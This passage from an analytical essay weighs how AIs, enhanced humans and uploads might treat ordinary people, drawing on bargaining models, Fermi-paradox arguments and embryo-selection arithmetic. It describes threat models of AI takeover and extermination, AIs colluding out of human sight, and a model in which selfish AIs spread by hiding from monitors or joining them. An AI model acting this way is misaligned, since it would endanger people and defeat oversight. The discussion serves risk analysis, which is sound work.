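An AI that is growing stronger also has trouble making credible promises, because it can offer generous terms today and impose worse ones later. Humans who expect this may prefer to stop it while they can, even though both sides would gain from a promise that the AI was certain to keep. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) describes the resulting standoff as a game with two stable outcomes, one in which neither side attacks and one in which each attacks because it expects the other to. The peaceful outcome does not require shared values, but each side must have good reason to trust the other's restraint.

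Barnett has also argued that an AI with no need for humans has less reason to harm them. Mohseni agrees that people would lose nothing if the AI could get all it wanted without touching anything of theirs. But an AI could ruin people by outbidding them for land, energy and materials, without attacking anyone.

### Whether rivalry among AIs protects people

In Thompson's model, rivalry helps people because they can take their labour elsewhere. Mohseni's model includes a similar effect. AIs that compete for human cooperation bid up the share that people receive, but however many AIs compete, that share can't exceed 1 − *θ*, the value of the cooperation to the winner. For example, competition can raise people's share to 20% if the winner would lose 20% of its output without them, but only to 1% if it would lose 1%.

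People compete with one another too. If an AI can get the same work from any of several groups, they undercut one another until none of them receives more than it would without a deal. Only those who control something the AI can't get elsewhere, such as a key stage in making chips, keep much bargaining power. A few people might therefore do very well out of rivalry among AIs while most gain nothing.

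The AIs might also stop competing. Thompson treats collusion as a return to rule by a single AI, and the American and Chinese AIs in *AI 2027* collude long before people notice. Copies of one model, or AIs that belong to one company, may never compete at all. The agents that broke into Hugging Face readily helped one another, although they came from a single company and had no territory to defend.

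Rivals that don't collude may fight. Thompson's AIs care only about their own takings, so an AI that loses its workers to a neighbour just earns less. In a war it would also care about what its enemy gains. People who made zinc for the other side would be military targets, and an AI about to lose a region might destroy the factories and kill the people there to stop its rival from using them. The productivity that protects people under a secure ruler would therefore endanger them in a war. Christiano warns that AIs at war might also seize resources as fast as possible. An AI that might not survive the month would have little reason to preserve next year's tax revenue.

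The essayist who writes as A. Nobody describes an extreme version. An AI built to destroy its competitors would strike them first, suddenly and in secret, and would then kill humans because they could build new competitors. One such AI would force all the others to strike first as well. The essay is openly speculative, and this last step is weak because striking first is the safest choice only if the strike is almost certain to succeed. A. Nobody admits that hidden backups would make it hard to destroy an AI completely. A failed attack would reveal the attacker to every other AI. A. Nobody also argues that an AI that spent its resources on exterminating humans would leave itself exposed to more dangerous enemies, so rivalry might protect people for a time.

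Such caution might not prevent a war. Thompson looks for equilibria, in which each side's choice is the best response to the other's. But in Center on Long-Term Risk's *A high-level model of AI bargaining*, AIs can commit to a course of action and need not reach an equilibrium. Two AIs could each commit to a demand that the other had already committed to refuse.

People can also die in a conflict they take part in. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) includes a story in which humans go to war over whether to accept rule by a group of AIs. A large part of humanity dies, and the side the AIs support wins. The survivors live pleasantly until the AIs have built enough robots to run the economy without people. The AIs then harvest the biosphere, humans included, for materials and fuel. The survivors die because the AIs no longer need them, which could happen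 without a war.

Peaceful competition could also endanger people, but more slowly. An AI that leaves resources for people has less to invest in its own growth than a selfish one that keeps everything. Mohseni calculates when selfish AIs would spread. Suppose AIs that care about people leave them 10% of their resources, and monitors catch half of the selfish AIs and confiscate 40% of their resources. A selfish AI then loses 20% on average, which is more than the 10% it saves by leaving people nothing, so selfish AIs don't spread. If they learn to hide and monitors catch only a fifth of them, the average loss falls to 8% and they do spread. If the monitors are themselves AIs from the same population, each selfish AI that joins them makes detection less likely. With the original numbers, selfish AIs take over once they make up more than half of the population.

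Rivalry is therefore most likely to help people early on, while AIs still need human work and nobody is fighting. Mohseni recommends using that period to make agreements that will bind AIs later, and to choose monitors from outside the population they watch. Salib and Goldstein (2026) would give AIs basic legal rights to encourage trade (examined in a later section). But any early agreement has to hold against AIs that may eventually out-think whoever enforces it. If other AIs enforce it, people's protection will depend on whether those AIs care about them.

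## AI civilisations elsewhere in the galaxy and what their absence shows

Nobody has observed how a superintelligence treats its makers. But if intelligent life has arisen on other planets, some of it probably built AI long before humans did, and astronomers might be able to see the results. So far they have seen none. Several writers have tried to infer from this absence whether AIs exterminate their makers, but have reached contradictory conclusions.

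The Fermi paradox is named after the physicist Enrico Fermi, who asked "Where is everybody?" in a conversation at Los Alamos in 1950. *Some Thoughts on the Future of Technosignature Searches* (2026) describes it as the conflict between an intuition that intelligent life is common and the lack of any evidence for it. Ivliev (2026) calculates in *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* that a probe moving at 1% of the speed of light could cross the galaxy in about ten million years, roughly a thousandth of the galaxy's age. Even one old civilisation whose machines could build more machines would therefore have had ample time to reach every star. In an essay quoted in LessWrong's entry *great filter*, Robin Hanson concludes that something stops almost all dead matter from ever giving rise to lasting, expanding life. This great filter could lie in our past, for example at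 the origin of life, or ahead of us.

### Garrett's argument that AI ends civilisations

The astronomer Michael Garrett (2024), in *Is Artificial Intelligence the great filter that makes advanced technical civilisations rare*, proposes that AI is the filter. He assumes that other technical civilisations arise in the Milky Way and develop AI early on. Rival groups would then use it as a weapon, and its very fast decisions could turn a limited conflict into a nuclear war that destroyed both the AIs and their makers. A civilisation that avoided this would go on to build a superintelligence that no longer needed its makers. It might see their demand for energy and space as a nuisance and kill them, for example with an engineered virus. Garrett doubts that merging with machines would save them, since an AI would gain little from a partner with a slow brain and a fragile body.

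Garrett thinks a civilisation spread over several planets would be safer, because if disaster struck one, the others could survive and learn from it. But superintelligence may be only decades away, while a self-sustaining settlement on another planet could take centuries. He therefore expects most civilisations to collapse before they settle another planet, and estimates that they last 100 to 200 years. A reader of the space blog Centauri Dreams objected that superintelligent AIs would reach any colony before the settlers did. If so, colonies offer much better protection against nuclear war than against a hostile superintelligence.

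Garrett uses the Drake equation to show how few such civilisations we could expect to detect. It estimates *N*, the number of civilisations in the galaxy that are sending out radio signals at any one time:

*N* = *R* × *f*₁ × *n* × *f*₂ × *f*₃ × *f*₄ × *L*

Here *R* is the number of stars that form each year, *f*₁ the fraction with planets, and *n* the average number of suitable planets around each of those stars. Together these come to about 0.1 a year. The next three factors are the fractions of suitable planets that develop life, of those that go on to develop intelligence, and of those that then develop technology. Garrett takes an optimistic value of 0.1 for their product. *L* is the number of years for which a civilisation sends out signals, so

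*N* ≈ 0.1 × 0.1 × *L* = 0.01*L*

If civilisations last 100 to 200 years, there are only one or two in the galaxy at a time, and radio surveys would probably miss them. If they lasted a million years, there would be 10,000.

A short lifetime is therefore enough to explain the silence, but it isn't the only explanation. Garrett notes that biologists suggest values for the last three fractions that are many orders of magnitude below his. If the product of those fractions were one in ten million, the galaxy would usually contain no civilisations even if each lasted a million years. The lifetime of 100 to 200 years comes from Garrett's guess about how long civilisations have between inventing AI and settling other planets.

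### What happens to the AIs afterwards

An AI that killed its makers and kept its own industry running would itself be a civilisation, and it might be easier to see than they were. The blog post *Unfriendly AI cannot be the Great Filter* uses this point to argue that, since we don't see any such AI and none has wiped us out, unfriendly AI can't be the main thing that stops civilisations like ours from spreading. Centauri Dreams' *Does Artificial Intelligence Explain the Fermi Question?* (2024) raises the same problem in its review of Garrett. He agrees that machines would be especially well suited to exploring the galaxy, and he takes the absence of any galactic civilisation as further evidence of a filter. But that inference works only if the AIs die too, as they would in the nuclear war he describes but not from the virus.

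Garrett's own figures imply one new technical civilisation every century, or about 50 million in the last five billion years. If AIs exterminated their makers in half of these cases, 25 million AI civilisations arose, and practically all of them must have perished, stayed near home or hidden. Some might have perished because they attacked before they could survive without their makers, but it is hard to believe that nearly all made that mistake.

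A simpler equation leads to the same conclusion. Let *n* be the number of planets on which life could begin, *p* the chance that such a planet produces a civilisation like ours, and *q* the chance that this civilisation goes on to colonise its galaxy. The number of colonising civilisations is *npq*. Since *n* is enormous and we see no colonisers, *p* or *q* must be tiny, but we can't tell which from their absence. An AI that exterminates its makers and then spreads does not lower *q*, and may raise it, because machines travel between stars more easily than living things.

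None of this shows that AI is safe. If *p* is tiny, humans may be the first in this part of the universe to come close to building a superintelligence, and the silence is no evidence of what it will do. Assuming that a successful AI would expand, the title of another post gives the two possible explanations for the silence: *the great filter is early or ai is hard*. *Why I am not too worried about AIpocalypse* argues that unless humans are unique, something must limit growth long before machines consume everything, so endlessly expanding AI is less of a worry than an unknown filter. But even if something stops AIs from consuming the galaxy, they might still consume the Earth.

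Garrett has since proposed an explanation in which nobody needs to die. Garrett (2025), in *Blink and you'll miss it*, suggests that civilisations soon adopt technology we can't detect. He assumes that a civilisation's technical level grows exponentially at a rate *α*, and that we can detect its technology only between a lower level *K*₁ and an upper level *K*₂. The number of years for which we can detect it is then

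*τ* = ln(*K*₂/*K*₁)/*α*

If *K*₂ is a million times *K*₁, the logarithm is about 14. The window then lasts 100 years if technology doubles every five years (*α* is about 0.14) and 20 years if it doubles every year.

Garrett puts this window into the Drake equation in place of *L*, and a window of 100 years again gives one detectable civilisation. In the 2024 model this result meant that civilisations died young, but in the 2025 model it is compatible with civilisations that last for aeons. The newer model is more convincing for radio than for heavy industry, because anything that uses a large part of a star's energy must give off waste heat, however advanced it is. Garrett therefore recommends searching for this heat.

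### Machines that attack other life

According to the berserker hypothesis, the galaxy is silent because self-replicating machines destroy other civilisations. The name comes from Fred Saberhagen's science fiction novels. The astronomer David Brin pointed out in 1983 that a single set of these machines could silence the whole galaxy. The machines could be obedient AIs with no aims of their own, built as weapons and still following the orders of makers who died long ago.

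The berserker hypothesis is hard to reconcile with humans still being here. Anders Sandberg and Stuart Armstrong argued in 2013 that even slowly replicating berserkers would very likely have reached us already. The objection is weaker if the machines set out only when they detect radio signals. People have been broadcasting for only about a century, so a machine travelling at a tenth of the speed of light could have detected our broadcasts and arrived by now only if it started within about nine light-years. But if berserkers are common enough to catch every civilisation soon after it discovers radio, it is a little surprising that none was that close.

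In *Extraterrestrial Artificial Intelligence*, a 2023 discussion paper from the IZA Institute of Labor Economics, Wim Naudé also expects alien AI to be dangerous. He thinks any advanced civilisation we meet will probably be an AI, and gives two reasons why it would threaten us.

One explanation for the absence of alien civilisations is the dark forest hypothesis, named after a novel by Liu Cixin. It holds that each civilisation has reason to hide and to destroy any other it finds, because it can't be sure of the other's intentions and a weak civilisation might suddenly become strong. Naudé illustrates this with a game in which Earth decides whether to broadcast. If Earth stays silent, both sides get 0. If it broadcasts, the aliens can ignore the signal, reply or strike. Ignoring it and replying also give both sides 0, but a strike destroys Earth and benefits the aliens by removing a possible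 future threat. The aliens therefore strike if Earth broadcasts, so Earth does better to stay silent.

The result depends largely on the payoffs, which give contact no value to either side and a strike no risk, although Naudé mentions that a strike could reveal the attacker's location. Suppose destroying Earth is worth 1 to the aliens, but they would lose 1,000 if a stronger civilisation noticed. They would then gain from striking only if the chance of being noticed was below one in a thousand. Hiding may also be impossible. Earth's atmosphere showed signs of life long before anyone had a radio, so an AI that feared future rivals could have sterilised the planet before anyone here could resist.

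Naudé's other reason is what he calls the galactic colonization imperative. Resources are finite, natural selection may favour civilisations that expand, and even a peaceful civilisation might colonise its neighbourhood before a hostile one could. An alien superintelligence would then want to take the Earth before humans spread into space. Soares similarly argues that an AI would kill people because they could build a rival.

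The dark forest hypothesis explains the silence by supposing that every civilisation is hiding. Colonisation should be visible, so Naudé needs another explanation for why we haven't seen it. Colonisation might leave large regions empty, and we might live in one of them. Humans might have evolved early, in which case Hanson's "grabby aliens" model suggests that we will meet an expanding civilisation in about 500 million years. A third possibility is that a filter stops almost every civilisation before it can expand.

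Naudé concludes that humans should develop AI faster, partly to defend themselves against alien AI. This is poor advice even if he is right about the danger. Taking an extra century to make AI safe would use up very little of 500 million years, while a misaligned AI built on Earth could kill everyone much sooner. He also concedes that his arguments may reflect human bias, and that superintelligent AIs might prefer to cooperate with or avoid one another.

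### AIs that stop expanding

Vallstrom (2026), in *Cooperative Evolutionary Pressure and Diminishing Returns Might Explain the Fermi Paradox*, interprets the same silence as a sign that superintelligent AIs are cooperative. He thinks evolution would favour cooperation among AIs for the same kind of reason that hunters share food. A hunter who has caught more than she can use loses little by sharing it, and those she helps may feed her when she catches nothing. Vallstrom also thinks extra resources eventually bring very little benefit. If the benefit grows with the logarithm of resources, going from one star to ten adds as much as going from ten billion to a hundred billion, so AIs would have little reason to colonise a galaxy. As evidence for his view, he points out that no AI has turned the solar system into raw material.

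Vallstrom's argument assumes that old societies or superintelligent AIs probably exist. If there are none, the silence is not evidence of what they are like. His evidence for diminishing returns comes mainly from human well-being, but an AI that wants to compute digits of pi could value its billionth star as much as its first. The argument also requires nearly all AIs to be restrained, since a single exception could fill the galaxy. Yet even the older language models in studies he cites behaved differently from one another, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet cooperating where GPT-4o did not.

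The astronomer Milan Ćirković (2008), in *Against the Empire*, denies that advanced societies must expand. He contrasts an "empire-state", which spreads from star to star, with a "city-state", which stays near home and tries to use its resources as efficiently as possible. He argues that the urge to fill every available space comes from natural selection, so a society of uploads or robots would probably lose it. Such a society could also live at home for a very long time. Fusion in a star turns less than 1% of its mass into usable energy, and Ćirković thinks the gravitational field of the star's remnant holds at least ten times as much. A city-state would be hard to see because it would waste very little energy.

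Ćirković is right that expansion isn't inevitable, but a civilisation can have reasons to expand other than biological urges. Bostrom's convergent reasons for acquiring resources apply to machines too, and an AI with an unlimited goal would seek more stars whatever its origins. Ćirković says the absence of galactic empires only weakly supports his model.

Even if AIs stay in their home systems, they could still threaten their makers, who live there too. An AI with only one star would give up about 4.5 parts in ten billion of its energy by leaving the Earth its sunlight. For an AI with a hundred billion similar stars, the share would be a hundred billion times smaller. An AI that stayed in one system and tried to use all its star's light might therefore be more dangerous to its makers than one that spread across the galaxy, although it would leave everyone else alone.

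*Artificial versus Biological Intelligence in the Cosmos* (2020) also suggests that AIs, though they dominate space, ignore unrelated biological life, which is neither a threat nor a resource to them. This prediction doesn't cover how AIs treat the species that built them, which might well be both a threat and a resource.

### Evidence that could decide between them

The lack of detected signals from other civilisations has led Garrett to suspect that AI destroys civilisations, Naudé to fear AIs that hide and attack, and Vallstrom to expect AIs that cooperate. Different discoveries would support each account.

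| Account | What happens | What would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Garrett's 2024 argument | AIs and their makers both perish | Ruins of young civilisations, with no surviving machines |
| Berserkers | Machines destroy other civilisations | Destructive probes, or signals that stop soon after they begin |
| Dark forest | Civilisations hide and strike first | An attack on a civilisation that had revealed itself |
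| Vallstrom | AIs cooperate and limit their growth | Several old AI societies living in peace |
| Ćirković | Advanced societies stay compact | An old, efficient society around one star |
| Ivliev | Surviving civilisations expand quietly | Small probes or traces of mining in the solar system |

Ivliev thinks that civilisations usually fail before they can build a self-sustaining industry in space, but any that succeed will spread. Launching a 10-kilogram probe at 1% of the speed of light takes at least 12.5 gigawatt-hours, about as much energy as sunlight delivers to a square kilometre of space near the Earth in nine hours. One probe a year for 10,000 years would be enough to visit every target within 100 light-years. He expects such probes to carry genomes, embryos and cultural archives, so in his account machines would help preserve organic life. But he relies on the absence of small probes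 as evidence while also predicting that they would be hard to notice. The absence of galaxy-wide engineering is much stronger evidence.

*A Less Terrifying Universe?* (2025) considers the more mundane possibility that limits on technology keep civilisations from doing anything so impressive. Finding that life had started independently on Mars would make the origin of life a less plausible filter, and the filter would be more likely to lie ahead of us. Bostrom therefore hopes that searches for alien life find nothing. However, a filter ahead of us could be AI, nuclear war or something nobody has thought of.

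Because of a selection effect, we can also infer little from our own survival about how common expanding AIs are. Observers like us can exist only where such AIs haven't arrived. If one had taken over the Earth a billion years ago, humans would not have evolved. Distant galaxies are better evidence, because we could see large-scale engineering there without being in its path. But we see those galaxies as they were when their light set out, and a civilisation expanding at nearly the speed of light would reach us soon after the first sign of it.

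The silence is also no reason to think that AIs with their own aims are more dangerous than transhumans or the owners of obedient AIs. A galactic empire of uploads, or of living beings served by obedient machines, would be about as visible as one run by independent AIs, and we see none of them. To learn how AIs treat their makers, astronomers would have to find a machine civilisation and work out what had happened to the species that built it. Even if they found a planet full of the makers, alive beside a vast machine industry, they would not know from that whether the machines had chosen to spare the makers or were still obeying them.

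## Enhanced humans against unenhanced humans

Human history offers far more evidence than astronomy about how strong groups treat weak ones. In *Protecting the Endangered Human*, the legal scholars Annas, Andrews and Isasi (2002) used that history to argue that genetic engineering could end in genocide. They warned that enhanced people might exterminate ordinary people, or that ordinary people might kill the enhanced first.

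### A new species and a treaty to prevent it

The argument starts with cloning, which was in the news because scientists had announced the birth of Dolly, a cloned sheep, five years earlier. Annas and colleagues expected that anyone who could clone a person would soon try to alter the copied genes to make a "better" child. If that worked, other parents would want the same for their children, and the altered people would eventually form a new species or subspecies. Its members would probably regard ordinary people as savages, "fit for slavery or slaughter". Ordinary people might see the newcomers as a threat and attack while they still could.

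Ordinary people might kill enhanced people because they feared an attack that nobody had planned, even if contempt never developed. Annas and colleagues call species-altering experiments potential weapons of mass destruction. They think no scientist or company has any more right to redesign humans than to design a lethal virus. They also didn't expect enhancements to reach everyone. When they wrote, fewer than one person in ten worldwide had access to contemporary medicine, and more than 40 million Americans had no health insurance.

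Annas and colleagues proposed a Convention on the Preservation of the Human Species that would oblige member countries to outlaw any attempt to start a pregnancy with a cloned embryo, or with an embryo, egg or sperm deliberately altered in a way that descendants would inherit. Countries would also have to supervise fertility clinics and embryo laboratories, and none could exempt itself from any of the terms. Annas and colleagues wanted an international ban because doctors can cross borders. When American lawmakers threatened to stop the physicist Richard Seed from cloning people, he said he would open a clinic in Mexico.

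The weakest part of their plan is that they left the details of enforcement for later. Gregory Stock, who favours altering embryos, argued that every country would have an economic incentive to break such a treaty and capture the market. The United Nations could not agree even on a French and German proposal to ban only the cloning of people. In November 2003, a UN committee voted 80 to 79 to put the subject off for two years, according to the Center for Genetics and Society's *2003 CGS Report on the UN Cloning Treaty Negotiations*.

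The convention would also leave large gaps. It covers altered embryos, but not brain implants or the selection of one unaltered embryo over another, a service several companies now sell.

### Bostrom's reply

Bostrom (2005), in *In Defense of Posthuman Dignity*, replied that there is always some risk of one group deciding to enslave or kill another. Modern societies have laws and institutions to prevent this, and they work even though citizens differ greatly in strength and intelligence. He saw no reason why adding some enhanced people should make them fail. He also doubted that there would be two camps, and expected a continuum of people with different enhancements, overlapping with the range of unenhanced people. He pointed out that the tallest 90% of the population do not unite to kill or enslave the shortest 10%, although in principle they could.

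Kornienko (2025), in *Creating Superhumans, Disrupting Human Nature*, gives biological reasons to doubt that a new species would form. Any two people differ at about 3 million places in their DNA, or one in every thousand. A human and a Neanderthal differ at roughly three in every thousand, and Kornienko thinks enhancement is very unlikely to produce even two in a thousand. Populations become separate species mainly when they stop having children together, and she guesses that enhanced people would have to avoid having children with unenhanced people for about a thousand years. Altering the genes that let sperm and egg recognise each other could speed this up, but few parents would want a child who could not have children with most of humanity. She concludes that only a totalitarian state that controlled reproduction could create a separate species.

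This is convincing about species, but people can commit genocide against members of their own species. Kornienko herself notes that racists have treated other humans as a subspecies without any genetic basis, and that the public might come to see enhanced people the same way.

Bostrom makes an exception for a being, or a small group, capable of taking over the planet. He thinks its creators would have a duty to make sure it had humane inclinations and no psychopathic ones. This exception covers the most powerful transhumans, so his reassurance applies mainly to the early stages of enhancement. The warning from Annas and colleagues applies mainly to a late stage, and the two views therefore conflict less than they appear to.

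### What the historical comparisons support

*The Man on the Moon, Immortality, and Other Millennial Myths* (Annas, 2000), published two years before the treaty proposal, sets out the history behind it. Crusaders killed Muslims as infidels, and Spanish conquerors killed and subjugated the peoples of Mexico and Peru as heathens. The Nazis murdered people they considered subhuman. Some on the Allied side used similar language, calling the Japanese "monkey men". Annas concludes that humans readily label an enemy as less than human to justify killing.

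These cases show that genocide doesn't require a biological difference between killers and victims, but not that such a difference would make genocide more likely, because the killers had no greater natural abilities than their victims. The Spaniards had steel weapons, horses and guns, and Annas acknowledges in a footnote that disease, especially smallpox, killed more people in the Americas than weapons did. The conquest is therefore partly an example of a stronger group causing a catastrophe it didn't entirely intend.

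Both sides in each of these cases were the same species, whereas *Homo sapiens* and the Neanderthals were arguably different ones. Kornienko reports that there is no substantial evidence that *Homo sapiens* killed Neanderthals in large numbers. The Neanderthals disappeared about 40,000 years ago, probably because they adapted less well to a changing climate, competed with *Homo sapiens* for resources and interbred with them. The physicist Stephen Hawking similarly thought that people without enhancements would presumably "die out, or become unimportant", which would be extinction or disempowerment without extermination.

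History also supports Bostrom's view. Western societies have extended full moral status to men without property, women and non-white people, and he sees no reason why including one group should mean excluding another. But these groups were as able as the people who had excluded them, and they could strike, organise and fight. Unenhanced people might have much less bargaining power.

A closer precedent is how societies treat people with severe mental disabilities. Many modern states protect them, as Bostrom's argument would predict. But Nazi Germany was also a modern state with courts, police and hospitals, and its officials and doctors carried out a eugenics programme to kill people the regime called "useless eaters". Institutions protect weak people only as long as those who run them want to. If enhanced people gradually became most of the judges, officers and civil servants because they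 were better at the work, everyone else would depend on their goodwill.

Kornienko thinks they would probably have that goodwill. She points out that mathematicians and professional athletes are far above average in some respects and have not founded supremacist movements, which tend to attract people of low status and little education. This is somewhat reassuring, but highly educated people have also served such movements. At one of the Nuremberg trials, for example, most of the 23 defendants were physicians.

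### Whether a continuum prevents two camps

The larger the enhancement, the less enhanced and unenhanced people overlap in ability. IQ tests have an average of 100 and a standard deviation, a measure of spread, of 15. Suppose enhanced people average *d* points more than unenhanced people, with the same spread. The difference in score between a randomly chosen enhanced person and a randomly chosen unenhanced one then has an average of *d* and a standard deviation of 15 × √2, or about 21. If *d* is 7, the enhanced person scores higher about 63% of the time, and nobody could reliably tell from ability which group a person belonged to. If *d* is 45, the enhanced person scores higher about 98% of the time.

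A continuum could remain even with a large *d* if many people had enhancements of intermediate strength. But people can draw a sharp line through a continuum. Ancestry is a matter of degree, yet the Nazis' Nuremberg Laws classified Germans by how many Jewish grandparents they had. Enhancement would be even easier to classify, because medical records would show whether a clinic had altered an embryo. People could form political camps based on those records even if the two groups had much the same abilities.

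Family ties between enhanced and unenhanced people offer better protection than the overlap in their test scores. The first enhanced children will all have unenhanced parents, and many will have unenhanced brothers and sisters. If either group attacked the other, it would be attacking its own relatives. This protection would weaken over several generations if enhanced people married only each other.

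### The Artilect War

In his 2005 book *The Artilect War*, which he later condensed into a paper, the AI researcher Hugo de Garis expects humanity to divide over whether to build godlike machines. He calls them artilects, short for artificial intellects, and thinks they could have trillions of trillions of times the mental capacity of a human.

De Garis describes three parties. The Cosmists want to build artilects, partly out of something like religious awe. The Terrans want to prevent it, because artilects might come to see humans as pests and wipe them out. The Cyborgs, whom Singularity Weblog's *Hugo de Garis on AI* calls Cyborgists, want to become artilects by adding components to their own brains. Some Cyborgs hope this will end the dispute, since everyone could become an artilect. De Garis thinks it would make matters worse, because Terrans would see little difference between an advanced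 Cyborg and an artilect, and each new Cyborg would alarm them further.

In his forecast, humans on both sides kill billions of people in a war that could happen without artilects killing anyone or even existing. The Terrans attack early because they can win only before the artilects exist. They begin by assassinating company heads and burning robot factories, then seize a world government in a coup and start to exterminate Cosmists and Cyborgs. They accept millions of deaths because they believe they are saving billions of lives. But the Cosmists have foreseen the attack and armed themselves, so the purge turns into a world war fought with late 21st-century weapons.

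Annas and colleagues also imagine ordinary people striking first, and in both cases the side that expects to become weaker has more reason to attack early. That reason is weaker if the other side gains strength slowly, because waiting another year adds little danger and leaves time to negotiate. Waiting looks much more dangerous if the other side might become unbeatable within months.

De Garis gets his death toll by extending a line through the Napoleonic Wars (about 1 million dead), the First World War (20 million) and the Second (50 to 100 million). Three points are a poor basis for a forecast, and no war since 1945 has killed as many as the Second World War. His evidence that people will divide so bitterly is also thin. He asks audiences at his talks whether humanity should build artilects, and they usually split about evenly. But he adds that most people, himself included, are highly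 ambivalent, and ambivalent people are unlikely to start a war of extermination.

His Terrans also overlook less drastic measures. A government that wanted to prevent artilects could close the computing centres without killing the Cosmists, and rival governments could agree to a slowdown and check each other's compliance. Such measures might fail, and people might then turn to violence. But de Garis gives little reason to think that nobody would try them first.

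### How fast genes could raise intelligence

Embryo selection is the form of genetic enhancement that parents can already buy. A clinic fertilises several eggs outside the body and reads the embryos' DNA. It combines thousands of tiny genetic influences on a trait into a "polygenic score" for each embryo, and the parents choose which embryo to implant.

When embryo selection was still a proposal, Shulman and Bostrom predicted in *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement* (2014) that its effects over the next 50 years would be significant but probably not drastic, though they could become large over more than one generation. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, which extends their work using the science of 2016 and 2017, put the maximum gain from choosing the best of ten embryos at 9 IQ points. Freedom Bunker's *AI Designer Babies?* (2026) cites a lower estimate from a 2019 study in the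 journal *Cell*, about 2.5 points with five embryos and 3 with ten.

Companies now claim more. *These companies help parents try to pick their babies' traits* (Stein, 2026) describes one, Herasight, that screens embryos for height, longevity and IQ. A competitor, Nucleus Genomics, announced in September 2026 that its new model could "optimize embryo DNA for 14 IQ points". The 14 points are the expected gap between the best and the worst of ten embryos. According to the company's white paper, choosing the best embryo instead of an average one gains about 7 points with ten embryos and about 5 with five.

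A standard formula shows where the 7 points come from:

gain = *i* × *r* × *s*

Here *i* is how far the best embryo's score is likely to exceed the average, in standard deviations, which is about 1.54 for ten embryos. *r* is the correlation between the score and actual ability among siblings, and *s* is the standard deviation of siblings' IQs around their family's average, roughly 10.6 points. Nucleus says its score accounts for about 19% of the variance between siblings, so *r* is √0.19, or about 0.44. The gain is 1.54 × 0.44 × 10.6, or about 7 points. The company's arithmetic is consistent, and the dispute is about whether *r* is that high. If *r* were 0.18, the gain would be about 3 points, as in the 2019 estimate.

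Independent bodies are sceptical. A week before the announcement, the American advertising industry's watchdog found that Nucleus had not shown that it could accurately identify the embryo with the highest IQ. Nucleus said it would appeal. In December 2025 the American Society for Reproductive Medicine concluded that clinics should not yet offer this kind of screening because it was unproven. Live Science's *New tech allows parents to 'score' IVF embryos for desirable traits* adds that many effects that look genetic in such scores reflect where people live and their social circumstances. Nucleus partly meets this objection by testing its score on about 40,000 siblings, who usually grow up in the same circumstances. But the siblings all had European ancestry, and the scores work less well for people of other ancestries.

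Even if the company is right, 7 points is a small advantage. With the same value of *s*, two ordinary siblings differ by about 12 points on average. To create a distinct class, families would have to repeat the selection for generations and choose their partners carefully. If both parents come from selected families, each round could add another 7 points. If a selected person always has children with an unselected partner, each child inherits half of the selected parent's advantage and gains 7 points from the next selection, so the advantage approaches a limit of 14 points.

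| Years until the children are adults | IQ gain with selected partners | IQ gain with unselected partners | New AI generations in the same time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 7 | 7 | 50 |
| 50 | 14 | 10.5 | 100 |
| 75 | 21 | 12.3 | 150 |
| 100 | 28 | 13.1 | 200 |

The table assumes 25 years per human generation, six months per AI generation, and gains that keep adding up, though the gains would probably shrink as families used up the available genetic variation. Even if they didn't shrink, an average lead of 45 points would take seven generations, or 175 years, of enhanced people marrying only each other. Kornienko's point about reproduction therefore applies to abilities as well as to species, because enhanced people who marry freely would not get far ahead of everyone else.

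The speed of AI progress is also much less certain than the length of a human generation. If progress became ten times faster, as Chan and colleagues think possible, 25 years would bring as much progress as 250 years at the present pace.

Editing genes could in principle bring larger gains than choosing among embryos. But Kornienko says that countries throughout the world ban heritable editing, and that the leading method, CRISPR, is not yet safe or reliable enough for human embryos. Biologists might also learn to make eggs and sperm from stem cells. A laboratory could then run several rounds of selection without waiting for anyone to grow up, and cover many rows of the table in a few years. The resulting child would still take about two decades to grow up.

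### Where brain implants stand

Brain implants avoid that delay because adults can receive them, but so far they have mainly restored lost abilities. In trials, people with paralysis have used implants to move a cursor or turn attempted speech into words. No implant has given a healthy person anything like the abilities of de Garis's Cyborgs, and healthy people would need a large benefit to justify brain surgery.

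If implants did begin to raise intelligence, they could improve much faster than genes. People could replace the hardware every few years, and an implant that relied on an outside computer would improve whenever the computer did. But someone who left most of their thinking to the outside computer would be hard to distinguish from the owner of an obedient AI.

### How much warning unenhanced people would have

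If enhancement is genetic, unenhanced people would have decades of warning. Companies advertise their services, clinics keep records, and a child from an embryo selected in 2027 won't turn 18 until about 2045. AI may speed up biological research, but it can't shorten childhood much. Recent forecasts put a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, so unless people halt AI or it stalls, machines will probably transform the world long before genetically enhanced people are old enough to threaten anyone.

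The first enhanced generation would also have more to fear than the people around it. Its members would be few, scattered among ordinary families, and still dependent on other people's work. Terrans, as de Garis describes them, would find them easy to attack. The danger to unenhanced people would grow later, if enhanced people came to run most institutions and machines replaced ordinary workers. Some enhancements could also make an attack less risky for the attackers. For example, a group with inherited resistance to a virus would have less reason to fear using it as a weapon.

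Slow enhancement would give people warning but no obvious moment to act on it. Each family that raises one child's IQ by a few points does little harm, so objectors would have trouble saying which step went too far. The slow pace would also leave time for measures that would be useless against a fast-growing AI, such as paying for poorer families' enhancements or ensuring that unenhanced people keep a share of public offices.

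Enhancements for adults would give much less warning than embryo selection. A breakthrough in implants could change the balance of power within years, and an upload could be running in thousands of copies long before a selected embryo had grown up.

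## Copied human minds: Robin Hanson's em economy

Whoever owned an upload of a trained adult could copy it like any other software. In *The Age of Em* (2016), Hanson works out what would follow if such copies, or "ems", became cheap. He expects ems to take over most human jobs, perhaps within a century, and to build an economy that doubles every few weeks. Ems would vastly outnumber ordinary humans and hardly need their labour, but he expects most humans to live in comfortable retirement on what they own.

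### Scanning, modelling and running a brain

Anders Sandberg, quoted in *Can software suffer?* (2014), describes emulation as scanning a particular brain in detail, building a software model from the scan and running it. Current scanning methods destroy the brain. Technicians preserve it with chemicals, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and photograph the slices with electron microscopes. Software then traces each neuron from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes. The result is a connectome, a map of the connections between neurons.

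*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes simulation, which reproduces only what a brain does, from emulation, which also reproduces how the brain does it. A language model trained on someone's diary would be a simulation. It could imitate her style and opinions, but if asked about a childhood memory missing from the diary, it would probably make one up. An emulation would work the way her brain works, so it would either retrieve the memory or report that it had none.

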